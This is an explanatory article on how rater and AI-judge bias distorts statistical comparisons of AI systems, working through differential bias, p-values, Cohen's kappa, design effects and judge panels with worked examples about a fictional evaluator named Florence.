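# Rater and Evaluator Bias in Comparisons of AI Systems

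## How AI systems are compared, and where bias can enter

Researchers, companies and governments compare AI systems by giving them the same tasks and scoring the results. When a task has one correct answer, such as a multiple-choice question, a few lines of code can score it. A summary, an essay or a piece of advice has many acceptable versions, so someone has to decide how good each one is. A person who does this is called a rater. Evaluators (the people or organisations that run comparisons) increasingly use another AI model instead, called a judge, an autograder or an "LLM-as-a-judge". An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.

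Raters and judges make some random errors, which tend to cancel out over many answers. Bias is error in a consistent direction. When it favours one system, a comparison can show a difference in quality that does not exist, hide a real one, or rank the worse system higher.

### Three ways to score an answer

The most familiar method is a rating on a scale, usually with a rubric. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, defines a rubric as a set of scoring levels with explicit criteria for each. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fictional researcher, Florence, who asks AI systems where statisticians decided to reinforce aircraft in the Second World War and scores the answers from 1 to 10. "The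 areas with the least bullet holes" earns about a 3. An answer explaining that aircraft hit in those areas rarely returned earns a 9 or 10.

Right/wrong grading splits the decision into smaller ones. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, constructed 210 short answers to science questions and wrote a checklist of ten claims for each question. Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5, used as the judge, then marked each claim yes or no according to whether the answer contained it. The score is the number of yeses.

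In a pairwise comparison, the rater or judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. No one has to define what each score on a scale means, but a narrow win counts the same as a large one.

### From questions to scores

Suppose Florence has to choose between two systems, A and B. She puts 100 questions to both, has a judge rate all 200 answers from 1 to 10, tests whether the averages differ, and publishes the result. Bias can enter through the questions she chooses, the judge she chooses, what the judge can see, the rating scale, the analysis, and what she chooses to report.

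Bias can enter first through the questions. If A's developers trained it on some of them, A will score higher than it would on new ones. Small changes in wording or format can also change how systems rank, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI. If Florence spent a week refining her instructions while watching A's answers and then gave the same instructions to B, the comparison would favour A even if her scorer were perfectly fair.

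Next Florence needs a scorer, and the choice can matter a great deal. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries that a panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers had already rated. One AI judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together in a straight line, and 0 means no such relationship.) The crowdworkers' pooled ratings were reliable, so the gap looks more like a difference in what the two panels valued than a result of carelessness. If so, which system wins Florence's comparison could depend on whom she hires.

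Individual raters also differ in how harsh they are. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, re-analysed ratings of news summaries that 15 trained raters had produced for OpenAI. Three of the raters were consistently lenient and another three mostly severe. These differences matter little if every rater scores both systems. But if a severe rater scores most of system A's answers and a lenient one scores most of system B's, two equally good systems will get different averages. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises evaluators to use the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every system.

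Bias can also enter through information that has nothing to do with an answer's quality, such as which company made the system or which answer comes first. Some judges favour whichever answer they see first. Evaluators can hide the systems' names (blinding) and swap the order of the answers, but they cannot easily hide an answer's length or style, and judges often reward longer answers and text from their own model.

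The scale can distort results even when the scorer is fair. Some raters use only 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale, which makes real differences look smaller. Most of the raters in Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's data gave a great many 7s, the top mark, especially for accuracy and coherence. The summaries may have deserved those scores, but if two systems both get mostly 7s, the scale cannot show which is better.

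### Random error, constant bias and differential bias

Florence now has 200 ratings, each of which mixes the quality of the answer with the scorer's error. Random error pushes some ratings up and others down. With enough questions it averages out. Bias stays however many questions she adds, and its effect on the comparison depends on whether it is the same for both systems:

*observed gap = true gap + (bias for A − bias for B) + random error*

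If two systems, A and B, each deserve an average score of 7.0, a judge that scores every system half a point too high gives both 7.5. The scores are wrong, but the difference between them is still correctly zero. This is constant bias, and it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The Stanford AIMS Lab uses the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Such a thermometer still shows correctly which of two rooms is warmer. If the judge instead scores only A half a point too high, A gets 7.5 and B gets 7.0, so A appears to be better. This is differential bias, and subtraction does not remove it.

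Dubois and colleagues use a statistical model with one term for how harsh each grader is overall and another for how each grader treats each system. In one of their simulated examples, a judge gives both systems lower scores than an evaluator named Florence does, but she can still conclude that system A is better. In another, she compares judges from two model families, and the estimates suggest that each judge favours the system from its own family, which could bias her comparison.

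Real judges do not always fit either category. The judge in Zhu's study accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, which made it too generous by 0.46 claims per answer on average. This bias is not constant across answers, because an answer with more missing claims offers more chances for undeserved credit. At those rates, an answer that deserves 8 out of 10 would get about 8.2, and one that deserves 4 would get about 4.6. Two equally good systems would gain the same amount, but the gap between a strong system and a weak one would shrink from 4 claims to about 3.6. The top of a scale can also shrink the gap, because a judge that usually adds half a point cannot add it to an answer that already deserves a 10.

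### From scores to a published p-value

Florence subtracts B's rating from A's on each question to get 100 differences. Suppose their standard deviation, which measures how widely they scatter around their average, is 1.5 points. The average of 100 differences varies much less than a single difference does. Its typical error, called the standard error, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions, or 1.5 ÷ 10 = 0.15 points.

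A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the observed gap. If Florence repeated the study many times with new questions, and every assumption behind the calculation held, 95% of her intervals would contain the true gap.

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, here that A and B are equally good. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability of a test result at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis *and every other assumption* were correct. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less. A false positive is a significant result when there is no true difference. If A and B are equally good and all the other assumptions hold, 5% of tests will produce a false positive.

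Many people misread this as a 5% chance that any particular significant finding is wrong. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings in every group, including statisticians and people who teach research methods.

Here is what Florence would get from three different judges if A and B were equally good and, for simplicity, luck had favoured neither:

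| Judge | A's average | B's average | Gap | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 to 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Half a point too generous to both | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0.0 | −0.3 to 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Half a point too generous to A | 7.5 | 7.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | about 0.001 |

The interval in the last row is as wide as the others. Its width depends only on the number of questions and the scatter of the differences, and adding half a point to every one of A's ratings raises every difference by the same amount, so the scatter doesn't change. The interval describes sampling error, which is how far the result might have moved if Florence had drawn a different 100 questions. The judge would favour A on those questions too, so the bias shifts the interval without changing its width. More data makes the problem worse, because with 400 questions the interval would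 run from about 0.35 to 0.65, which is narrower but centred on the same wrong number. If the judge's favouritism varied from question to question, the interval would be a little wider but still in the wrong place. Greenland and colleagues accordingly describe confidence intervals as only a "best-case measure" of uncertainty. How large a bias has to be to mislead depends on the size of the study.

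The test has worked in the sense that A's scores really are higher, by more than chance would explain. A small p-value suggests that something among the test's assumptions, including the null hypothesis, may be wrong, without showing which. Here the faulty assumption is that Florence's judge treats A and B alike, but she will naturally conclude that the null hypothesis is wrong.

Florence's analysis can also introduce bias. In Zhu's study, the judge failed to return usable verdicts for 30 of the 210 answers, all of them to the same three questions. If the failures in Florence's study fell mainly on B's best answers, leaving those answers out, though natural, would make A win. She could also count five ratings of the same answer as five separate answers, which would make her standard error too small.

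The last choice is which results to publish. OpenAI's raters scored each summary for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. If Florence compared two equally good systems on four such measures, and the measures were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Real measures overlap, so the figure would be somewhat lower. Reporting only the significant measure would make a chance result look like a real difference. Preregistration, which means fixing the research plan before collecting any data, guards against this. Many comparisons include no statistical test. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

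### What agreement measures mean

A careful evaluator checks the judge's scores against human ratings before relying on them. According to Arawjo, researchers usually collect human ratings for a small sample, report how well the judge agrees with them, and then treat high agreement as justification for running their tests on the judge's scores for the full set.

The commonest measure for right/wrong grading is Cohen's kappa. Two graders who both pass most answers will often agree by luck, and kappa corrects for this:

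*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In a widely used scale, the statisticians Landis and Koch label values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". These cut-offs are a convention. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, an orthopaedic study that used them, describes them as arbitrary, though well recognised in its field.

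A judge can agree closely with human raters and still have a harmful bias, because kappa measures how much they disagree but not which system the disagreements favor. Suppose human raters pass exactly half of 100 answers from A and half of 100 from B. A judge matches the human verdict on all of B's answers but also passes 15 of A's that the humans failed. Judge and humans agree on 185 of the 200 answers, or 92.5%. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.85, which is labeled "almost perfect". Yet the judge passes 65% of A's answers and 50% of B's, and a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.03 even though the two systems are equally good. If the 15 mistakes had been split almost evenly, with eight on A and seven on B, kappa would still be 0.85, but the gap would be only one percentage point.

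Low agreement can be just as hard to interpret. For rating scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which treats a 6 and a 7 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 7. For the news summaries, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found weighted kappas between 0.31 and 0.50. On accuracy, two raters gave exactly the same score 68.5% of the time, but kappa was only 0.50, partly because so many of the scores were 7s. In a simulated example from Dubois and colleagues, agreement among graders was below zero, mainly because the human graders consistently gave higher scores than the judges. Agreement rose substantially once the researchers removed each grader's overall harshness. This constant bias cancels when Florence compares A with B.

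To learn how often a judge errs and in whose favour, an evaluator needs trusted scores for a sample of each system's answers. Statistics that need no human ratings can miss these errors. For example, Zhu measured how consistently the items on a checklist ranked the answers, and got 0.5223 from the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 from error-free verdicts. The statistic mostly reflected the set of answers.

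## How large a bias must be to produce a false finding

The chance that a biased judge produces a false positive can be calculated from the size of the bias, the scatter of the scores and the number of questions. Florence compared two equally good systems on 100 questions, and her judge favoured system A by half a point, which was enough to produce a false finding. If the judge had favoured A by only a tenth of a point, her chance of a false positive would have been about 10% instead of the usual 5%. With that smaller bias and 10,000 questions, a false positive would have been almost certain.

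### The threshold for average ratings

Let *d* stand for the differential bias, the judge's bias for A minus its bias for B. Florence divides the observed gap by its standard error to get a test statistic, usually written *z*. With *n* questions, and differences between A's and B's ratings that have standard deviation *s*, the standard error is *s*/√*n*. If the two systems are equally good, the true gap is zero and the sampling error averages out over many repetitions of the study, which leaves:

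*expected z = d ÷ (s/√n) = d√n/s*

Without bias, *z* averages zero and falls between −1.96 and 1.96 in 95% of studies, which is why researchers use 1.96 as the cut-off for a p-value of 0.05. Bias slides the whole range of likely results to one side. When *d* = 1.96*s*/√*n*, the results centre exactly on the cut-off, so about half of all studies will report a significant difference between two equal systems. Here is how large the bias has to be, as a fraction of *s*, to reach three different rates of false positives:

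| Questions | 10% false positives | 50% false positives | 80% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.065 | 0.196 | 0.280 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | 0.062 | 0.089 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.020 | 0.028 |

In Florence's study, *s* was 1.5 points, so the middle column gives 0.29 points on her ten-point scale with 100 questions, 0.09 with 1,000, and 0.03 with 10,000, a bias so small that few evaluators could rule it out.

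A reader can check a published result by taking half the width of its 95% confidence interval, which equals 1.96*s*/√*n*, and asking whether the judge might plausibly favour one system by that much. Arawjo constructed an example in which a student adds style rules to an AI system that gives feedback on job interviews, then has a judge score 60 pieces of feedback written with the rules and 60 written without them. The version with the rules scores 0.08 points lower out of 25, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98, and the student's software reports a tie. Half the interval's width is a little over one point. The judge in this example favours longer feedback, and the rules make the feedback shorter. If the judge scores the shorter version one point too low as a result, that version is actually almost a point better, and the software is wrong to report a tie.

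Bias against the better system can hide its advantage or, if large enough, make the worse system appear better. Suppose A really is better by 0.15 points, and Florence uses 1,000 questions. With an unbiased judge, she would get a significant result about 89% of the time. A bias of 0.15 points against A would cut that to 5%, the same as if there were no difference between the systems. A bias of 0.30 points would lead her to name B the winner about 89% of the time.

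Better study design does not necessarily protect against bias. When two systems answer the same questions, hard questions tend to lower both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared effect. Arawjo recommends paired comparisons for this reason. But pairing works by reducing *s*, which also lowers the threshold for a harmful bias. If each system's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the correlation between the two systems' ratings rises from 0.5 to 0.875, *s* falls from 1.5 to 0.75. This halves both the smallest true gap Florence can detect and the smallest bias that can mislead her.

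### Why more data makes a fixed bias more dangerous

Sampling error shrinks as the study grows, but *d* does not. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) examines a similar problem in opinion polls, where people choose whether to respond. It measures the resulting bias by the correlation between responding and holding a particular opinion. Data from a survey before the 2016 US presidential election suggest a correlation of about −0.005 for Trump voters, meaning that they were very slightly less willing to report their choice. That was enough to make about 2.3 million responses, from 1% of eligible voters, no more accurate than a random sample of about 400 people.

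The confidence intervals did not show this. In Meng's illustration with a correlation of the same size, the estimate is about 76 standard errors from the true value. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, quotes a remark that the problem is the error bars, "which should be the total error, not just the sampling error."

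Meng's formula covers bias in who responds and assumes that the recorded answers are accurate. A judge's favouritism is an error in the recorded scores, so the formula does not carry over directly. Meng's way of expressing the damage does. A biased study is worth as much as the unbiased study that has the same expected squared error. For Florence, the expected squared error is *s*²/*n* from sampling plus *d*² from bias, and setting the total equal to the error of an unbiased study gives:

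*equivalent number of questions = n ÷ (1 + n(d/s)²)*

If *d* is 0.05*s*, which is 0.075 points on Florence's scale, then 100 questions are worth 80 unbiased ones, 1,000 are worth 286 and 10,000 are worth 385. However many questions she adds, they can't be worth more than (*s*/*d*)², or 400, unbiased ones. Her false positive rate rises from about 8% with 100 questions to 35% with 1,000 and more than 99% with 10,000.

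### Win rates

When raters or judges pick the better of two answers, the usual summary is a win rate, the share of comparisons that system A wins. Two equally good systems should each win 50%. With *n* comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 0.5/√*n*, so a bias of 1.96 × 0.5/√*n*, or 0.98/√*n*, makes half of all comparisons between equally good systems significant.

A bias of this kind can produce a false finding even if it affects few votes. Suppose the rater ignores quality in a small share of comparisons and picks system A because of its name or style, and the rest split evenly. Since A would have won half of the affected comparisons anyway, its win rate rises by half of their share.

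| Votes | Bias needed, in percentage points | Share of comparisons that favouritism must decide |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 | 19.6% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 6.2% |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 2.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 0.6% |

With 10,000 votes, favouritism in one comparison out of 50 gives an even chance of a false finding. The table assumes the votes are independent.

### Right/wrong grading

A judge that marks answers right or wrong can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a system's true accuracy is *θ* (theta), the judge passes some of the correct answers and, by mistake, some of the wrong ones:

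*pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)*

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) start from this formula.

Suppose systems A and B each answer 1,000 questions and get 70% right. The judge's sensitivity is 0.95 for both, but its specificity is 0.80 for A and 0.60 for B, perhaps because B's wrong answers sound more convincing.

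| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that the judge passes | 665 of 700 | 665 of 700 |
| Wrong answers that the judge passes | 60 of 300 | 120 of 300 |
| Reported pass rate | 72.5% | 78.5% |

The six-point gap consists entirely of wrong answers from B. In a standard test that treats the two sets of answers as separate samples, the gap has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so *z* is about 3.1 and the p-value is about 0.002. With only about 390 answers from each system, Florence would still have an even chance of reporting a significant win for B.

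Cohen's kappa between this judge's verdicts and the truth is 0.69, which counts as "substantial" agreement, so it would again give little warning. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 had a false positive rate of about 37%.

How much a difference in specificity matters depends on how many wrong answers there are. For two equally accurate systems, the bias in B's favour is:

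*bias = θ × (B's sensitivity − A's sensitivity) + (1 − θ) × (A's specificity − B's specificity)*

When both systems are 70% accurate and each gives 1,000 answers, the judge's specificity must differ between them by about 13 points to create a 50% chance of a false finding. With 10,000 answers per system, a four-point difference is enough. If both systems were 95% accurate, a 20-point difference in specificity would add only one point to the measured gap, because only 5% of answers would be wrong. A two-point difference in sensitivity would add almost two points. Differences in sensitivity therefore matter more as systems become more accurate.

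The same formula applies to win rates, as Fiedler points out. Here sensitivity is the share of A's deserved wins that the judge awards to A, and specificity is the share of B's deserved wins that it awards to B. If each system deserves to win half the time, the reported win rate for A is 50% plus half the difference between sensitivity and specificity. A judge that awards A 90% of its deserved wins and B 88% of its own will report a 51% win rate for A, which is enough to produce a false finding at 10,000 votes.

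Real judges grade some systems more accurately than others. Fiedler had two AI judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, grade answers from two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Fiedler measures how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones using Youden's *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's. For Gemma 4 31B, the values were 0.53 and 0.18, respectively.

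The mathematics questions come close to a test for false positives because the two models were almost tied, with Gemma 3 ahead by 0.3 percentage points. Yet Gemma 3 was behind by a margin that would count as significant when judged by either Mistral Large (4.6 points, 95% interval 1.6 to 7.8) or Gemma 4 31B (3.8 points, 95% interval 0.7 to 7.0).

Yet the problem was hard to foresee from the estimates of *J*. For each judge, the interval for the difference in *J* between the two models' answers included zero. One reason is that the estimates were imprecise. For Mistral Large, the interval ran from −0.25 to 0.02, which is wide enough to include a harmful bias. *J* also adds sensitivity and specificity, so it can be the same for two systems even when the judge makes very different errors on them. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 for one system, and the reverse for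 another, *J* is 0.65 for both. If both systems had a true accuracy of 70%, the first would get a pass rate of 75.5% and the second 50.5%.

### Equal error rates shrink a true gap

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both systems, it does not invent a difference but makes real ones look smaller, as with the error rates in Zhu's study. Lee and colleagues rearrange the formula so that this is easier to see:

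*pass rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity)*

The last term is the same for both systems, so subtracting one pass rate from the other cancels it and leaves the true gap multiplied by *J*. In their example, a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so *J* is 0.6. This judge overstates the accuracy of any system that is less than 75% accurate and understates it for any system above 75%. Systems that are truly 60% and 90% accurate get pass rates of 66% and 84%, so a gap of 30 points becomes 18.

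This judge makes a study more likely to miss a real difference. Suppose one system is 70% accurate and another 75%, and each answers 1,000 questions. With perfect grading, a standard two-sample test would detect the difference about 71% of the time. With this judge, the expected gap is three points instead of five, and the test would detect it about 33% of the time. More data helps here because the smaller gap still favors the better system. The number of answers needed is roughly proportional to 1/*J*², so a *J* of 0.6 requires about 2.8 times as many as perfect grading.

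A *J* below zero would reverse the ranking, because the judge would pass wrong answers more often than correct ones. For any positive *J*, an evaluator who knows the two error rates can solve the formula for the true accuracy. Some proposed statistical corrections start from this calculation.

### What happens when ratings are not independent

Everything so far has assumed that Florence calculates her standard error correctly. The usual formula treats every score as independent evidence. But if 20 people each rate 50 answers, the 1,000 ratings reflect the tastes of only 20 people, and one unusual rater affects 50 ratings.

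Survey researchers met this problem long ago, because it is cheaper to interview several households in one village than to send interviewers all over a country, and neighbours tend to resemble each other. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, a chapter of a United Nations handbook, credit the statistician Leslie Kish with the term "design effect" (1965). It is the variance of an estimate under the design that researchers actually used, divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would have given. (Variance is the square of the standard error.)

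The formula for ratings follows in a few steps. Suppose that each score is the sum of an overall average, a leaning that belongs to the rater and appears in all of that rater's scores, and a remainder that is independent every time. Let *ρ* (rho) be the share of the scores' variance that comes from the leanings. It is also the correlation between two scores from the same rater. If *R* raters score *m* items each, the remainders average out over all *Rm* scores, but the leanings average out over only *R* raters:

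*variance of the average = ρs²/R + (1 − ρ)s²/(Rm) = (s²/Rm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]*

The part before the brackets is what the usual formula gives for *Rm* independent scores. The part inside them is the design effect:

*design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ*

The effective sample size is the number of independent ratings that would be equally informative, and it equals the number of ratings divided by the design effect. With 20 raters, 50 items each and a *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so 1,000 ratings are as informative as about 170 independent ones. The true standard error is √5.9, or about 2.4, times as large as the usual formula gives. A cut-off of 1.96 standard errors by the usual formula is therefore only about 0.8 true standard errors, and chance alone produces a larger difference about 42% of the time.

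The damage depends heavily on how she divides the work. With *ρ* still at 0.1:

| Raters | Items per rater | Total ratings | Design effect | Effective sample size | False positives if ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 1.4 | 714 | 10% |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 5.9 | 169 | 42% |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 20.9 | 48 | 67% |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 50.9 | 196 | 78% |

The last row has ten times as many ratings as the second but only slightly more information. With 20 raters and a *ρ* of 0.1, the effective sample size can never exceed 20 ÷ 0.1 = 200, so Florence has to hire more raters to learn more.

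Kish first proposed his formula on intuitive grounds. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, derived it from a statistical model and concluded that it gives a conservative value for the actual design effect. The formula assumes that every rater scores about the same number of items. When workloads differ widely, Kalton and colleagues recommend replacing *m* with a weighted average, the sum of the squared workloads divided by the sum of the workloads. In their example of five groups of 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40 households, the plain average is 20 but the weighted average is 26. With a *ρ* of 0.05, that raises the design effect from 1.95 to 2.25.

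The meaning of *ρ* depends on which systems each rater scores. If one group of raters scores only A's answers and another scores only B's, every difference in harshness between raters adds to the uncertainty. If each rater scores both systems on every item, general harshness cancels, but a rater's taste for one of the systems, such as a liking for A's short sentences, does not. The formula must then use the correlation between the *differences* (A's score minus B's) that the same rater gives on different items. This correlation can be much lower than the correlation between the raw scores, but even a low correlation can matter. With 20 raters who each score 50 items and a *ρ* of only 0.02, a test that ignores the correlation has a false positive rate of about 16%.

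Correlation can also come from the items. If Florence has five people rate the same 100 pairs of answers and counts 500 independent results, the formula applies with *m* = 5 and *ρ* as the correlation between the differences that two raters record for the same pair. If *ρ* is 0.5, the design effect is 3, her 500 results carry as much information as about 167 independent ones, and the false positive rate is about 26%. She can avoid this mistake by averaging the five ratings of each pair and testing the 100 averages.

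Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect using real ratings. They resampled datasets in which the same people had rated many items, and compared a simulated system that matched the human ratings with a worse one made by scrambling some of its responses. In one dataset, groups of raters had labelled social media comments for toxicity in batches of 20. The researchers needed 500 ratings to show a significant difference in accuracy when they ignored the batches, and 2,500 when they kept each batch's raters together. They tested no numbers of ratings between 250 and 500 or between 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase in ratings needed could be anywhere from about twofold to tenfold. In another dataset, 123 people had all rated the same 350 conversations for safety. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value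 for accuracy was 0.019 when the researchers ignored who gave each rating and 0.045 when they took it into account.

### Panels of judges

Some evaluators use several AI judges and average their scores or take a majority vote, in the hope that one judge's mistakes will be outvoted by the others. That works to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. Let *φ* (phi) be the average correlation between two judges' errors. The variance of the average of *k* judges' errors is then 1 + (*k* − 1)*φ* times as large as it would be if their errors were independent. The panel is worth:

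*effective number of judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)*

This is the same formula as before, with judges on one item in place of items from one rater. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies it to panels of AI models and credits it to Kish. As *k* grows, the result approaches 1/*φ* but never exceeds it. With a *φ* of 0.4, three judges are worth 1.7 independent ones, nine are worth 2.1, and a thousand are worth just under 2.5. With a *φ* of 0.1, nine judges are worth five, and the limit is ten. Kohli measured an average *φ* of 0.39 on one dataset, so that panel of nine is close to the 0.4 case.

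The formula assumes that every pair of judges has roughly the same correlation. If a panel contains four versions of one company's model and one model from another company, the average correlation doesn't show that four of the votes are nearly copies of each other.

A low effective number of judges does not by itself cause false positives. If Florence averages the panel's scores on each question and tests the averages, the judges' remaining random error adds to the scatter between questions, so her standard error accounts for it. Her result is just less precise than nine independent judges would give. False positives become more common if she treats the nine votes on each of 100 questions as 900 independent results. If the votes on a question have a correlation of 0.4, the design effect is 4.2 and the false positive rate is about 34%.

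The value of *φ* also does not show whether the panel is biased. Two panels can have the same *φ* even though one panel's shared mistakes fall equally on both systems and the other's fall mostly on one. The bias of a panel's average judgment is the average of its judges' biases. If four judges favour A and four favour B by the same amount, their biases cancel, but if all eight prefer longer answers and A's are longer, the panel is as biased as its average member.

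### Ignored correlation and shared bias

A rater's leaning towards A can add to either problem. Suppose we measured this leaning in every rater Florence might have hired. If the leanings average zero, some raters favour A and others favour B, and hiring more of them brings the result closer to the truth. The spread of the leanings produces *ρ*. If the average is not zero, it is *d*, and hiring more raters from the same population measures it more precisely but does not remove it.

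When Florence ignores correlation, her estimate is still right on average, but her interval is too narrow. Half of the 42% of studies that wrongly report a difference favour A and half favour B, so if she found a false win for A and repeated the study with 20 new raters, she would have only a 21% chance of finding it again. A shared bias instead pushes every study in the same direction, so if it is well above the threshold, nearly every replication with the same kind of rater or judge will find the same false result.

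Shared bias and correlated scores can occur together. Suppose 20 raters score 50 items each, with a *ρ* of 0.1 and a shared bias of 0.062*s*, the threshold for 1,000 independent scores. If Florence ignores the correlation, she will find a false difference in about 55% of her studies. If she uses the correct standard error, she will find one in about 13%, because the wider interval is more likely to include zero despite the bias. But with 2,000 such raters, a false finding is almost certain even with the correct standard error.

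A single AI judge is the extreme case, because it scores every answer and no other judge's bias can offset its own. If Florence treats it as one draw from all the judges she might have used, the design effect for 1,000 questions and a *ρ* of 0.1 is about 101, and her 1,000 scores carry as much information as about ten independent ones. But she cannot estimate this *ρ* from one judge's scores, because she cannot tell from them whether A is better or the judge consistently favors it. Meng makes the same point about surveys, where the responses contain no direct information about the people who did not respond. The size of the error became known only when the election gave the true result.

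## Simulated evaluations in which the truth is known

In a simulation, the researcher sets the true result before collecting any scores. A computer generates true scores for two equally good systems, adds a judge's errors, and runs an ordinary significance test. Because the true difference is zero, every significant result is a false positive, so the researcher can simply count them. Evaluators can rarely do this with real systems, because they run the comparison to find out which system is better.

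### Agreement and false positives

Arawjo ran many of these simulations, mainly to test statistical corrections, and also recorded the results without corrections. The simulated scores were right/wrong grades, continuous scores from 0 to 1, or whole-number ratings from 1 to 5. Sample sizes ran from 60 to 400. The judges' random error was set at 31 levels, from almost none to enough to make them barely better than chance. Their bias was 0.03, 0.07 or 0.30 standard deviations of the true scores. Arawjo repeated each combination 200 times, so a test that works properly should give about ten false positives per combination.

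For nine common significance tests, the average false positive rate on uncorrected ratings and continuous scores was between 15% and 17%. That average depends on the conditions Arawjo chose, which included judges with no bias.

On five-point ratings, false positives were most common when agreement between the judge and human raters was about 0.80 to 0.90, which evaluators would normally call "almost perfect". The rate returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. Most of the agreement measures Arawjo tried showed this pattern, including quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. On continuous scores, false positives became more common as the correlation between judge and humans rose. The false-positive rate stayed at 5% throughout for judges with the same random error but no bias, so random error alone did not cause the extra false positives.

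### Why a more accurate judge can be more misleading

A judge with less random error agrees better with people and gives the evaluator a smaller standard error. If the judge's bias stays the same, the smaller standard error makes the false difference caused by that bias more likely to be statistically significant.

Florence's study shows how this works. As before, each system's true scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and so do the differences between them. Her judge favours system A by 0.45 points, which is 0.30 standard deviations. With 100 questions, the threshold formula gives these results for judges with different amounts of random error:

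| Standard deviation of the judge's random error | Correlation with true scores | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 points | 0.32 | 11% |
| 3 points | 0.45 | 17% |
| 1.5 points | 0.70 | 41% |
| 0.75 points | 0.89 | 69% |
| None | 0.99 | 85% |

The judge in the last row makes no random errors but is the most likely to mislead her. Its correlation is high because correlation is computed across individual answers, whose true scores vary by far more than the judge's 0.45-point bias. The significance test uses the average of 100 differences, which has a standard error of only 0.15 points, so the same bias equals three standard errors.

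Correlation ignores constant bias by design, but measures that require the judge to give the same score as a person can miss favouritism too. If a judge using a five-point scale scored all of B's answers correctly but gave every one of A's an extra point, its quadratic-weighted kappa would be about 0.84. This assumes the same spread of true scores as in Arawjo's simulations and ignores the fact that a 5 cannot become a 6.

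In Arawjo's five-point results, false positives disappear at the highest levels of agreement because scores are rounded. A bias of 0.30 standard deviations is about 0.34 points on that scale. If an answer deserves a 3 and the judge makes no random error, its score of 3.34 rounds to 3 and the bias vanishes. If the judge also makes random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the score rounds up to 4 about 30% of the time and almost never down to 2, so the judge overrates the answer by about 0.29 points on average. A small amount of random error therefore restores most of the bias while agreement is still high. On a seven-point scale, where half a point is a smaller share of the spread, Arawjo found the most false positives at agreement of 0.92 to 0.95.

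### Right/wrong grades

Cohen's kappa is more useful for right/wrong grades, because a judge can favour a system only by grading some answers incorrectly, and each incorrect grade lowers kappa. In Arawjo's simulations, false positives were less common when kappa was higher, but the rate was still 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

A short calculation shows how much favouritism a given kappa allows. If half of each system's answers are correct, the judge's overall error rate is (1 − *κ*)/2. The worst case is that every error helps the same system:

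*largest possible false gap = 1 − κ*
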